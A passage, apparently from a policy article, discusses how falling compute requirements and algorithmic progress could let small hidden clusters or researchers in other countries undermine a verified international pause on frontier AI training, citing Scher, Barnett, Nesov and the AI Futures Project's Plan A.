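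Such clusters would also become useful for secret training. Sixteen H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilisation, perform 2×10^23 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed to match the paused frontier starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls 5× a year, it will fall 500-fold to that level in just under four years. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could then train an equally capable model in another year.

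Average rates also don't show sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A comparable invention during a pause could put the frontier within followers' reach before inspectors had lowered any compute limit. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

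Verifying such a ban would be hard but perhaps possible. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work to cover. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems can do the research.

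Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international deal, would make algorithmic progress public. In backslashN's summary of the reasoning, publication is safe if inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the new methods. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP makes that condition harder to meet. One commenter on the post concluded that secret projects are easier than the AI Futures Project assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

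Nesov was less alarmed, because the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If the first Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and 2026 methods cut that to a third, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP, far beyond any hidden cluster of a few chips. But publication would spread each later saving to every developer at once. Followers would then keep pace with the best methods in the world, and the waits in the first table would apply to all of them, including those with little or no research staff.
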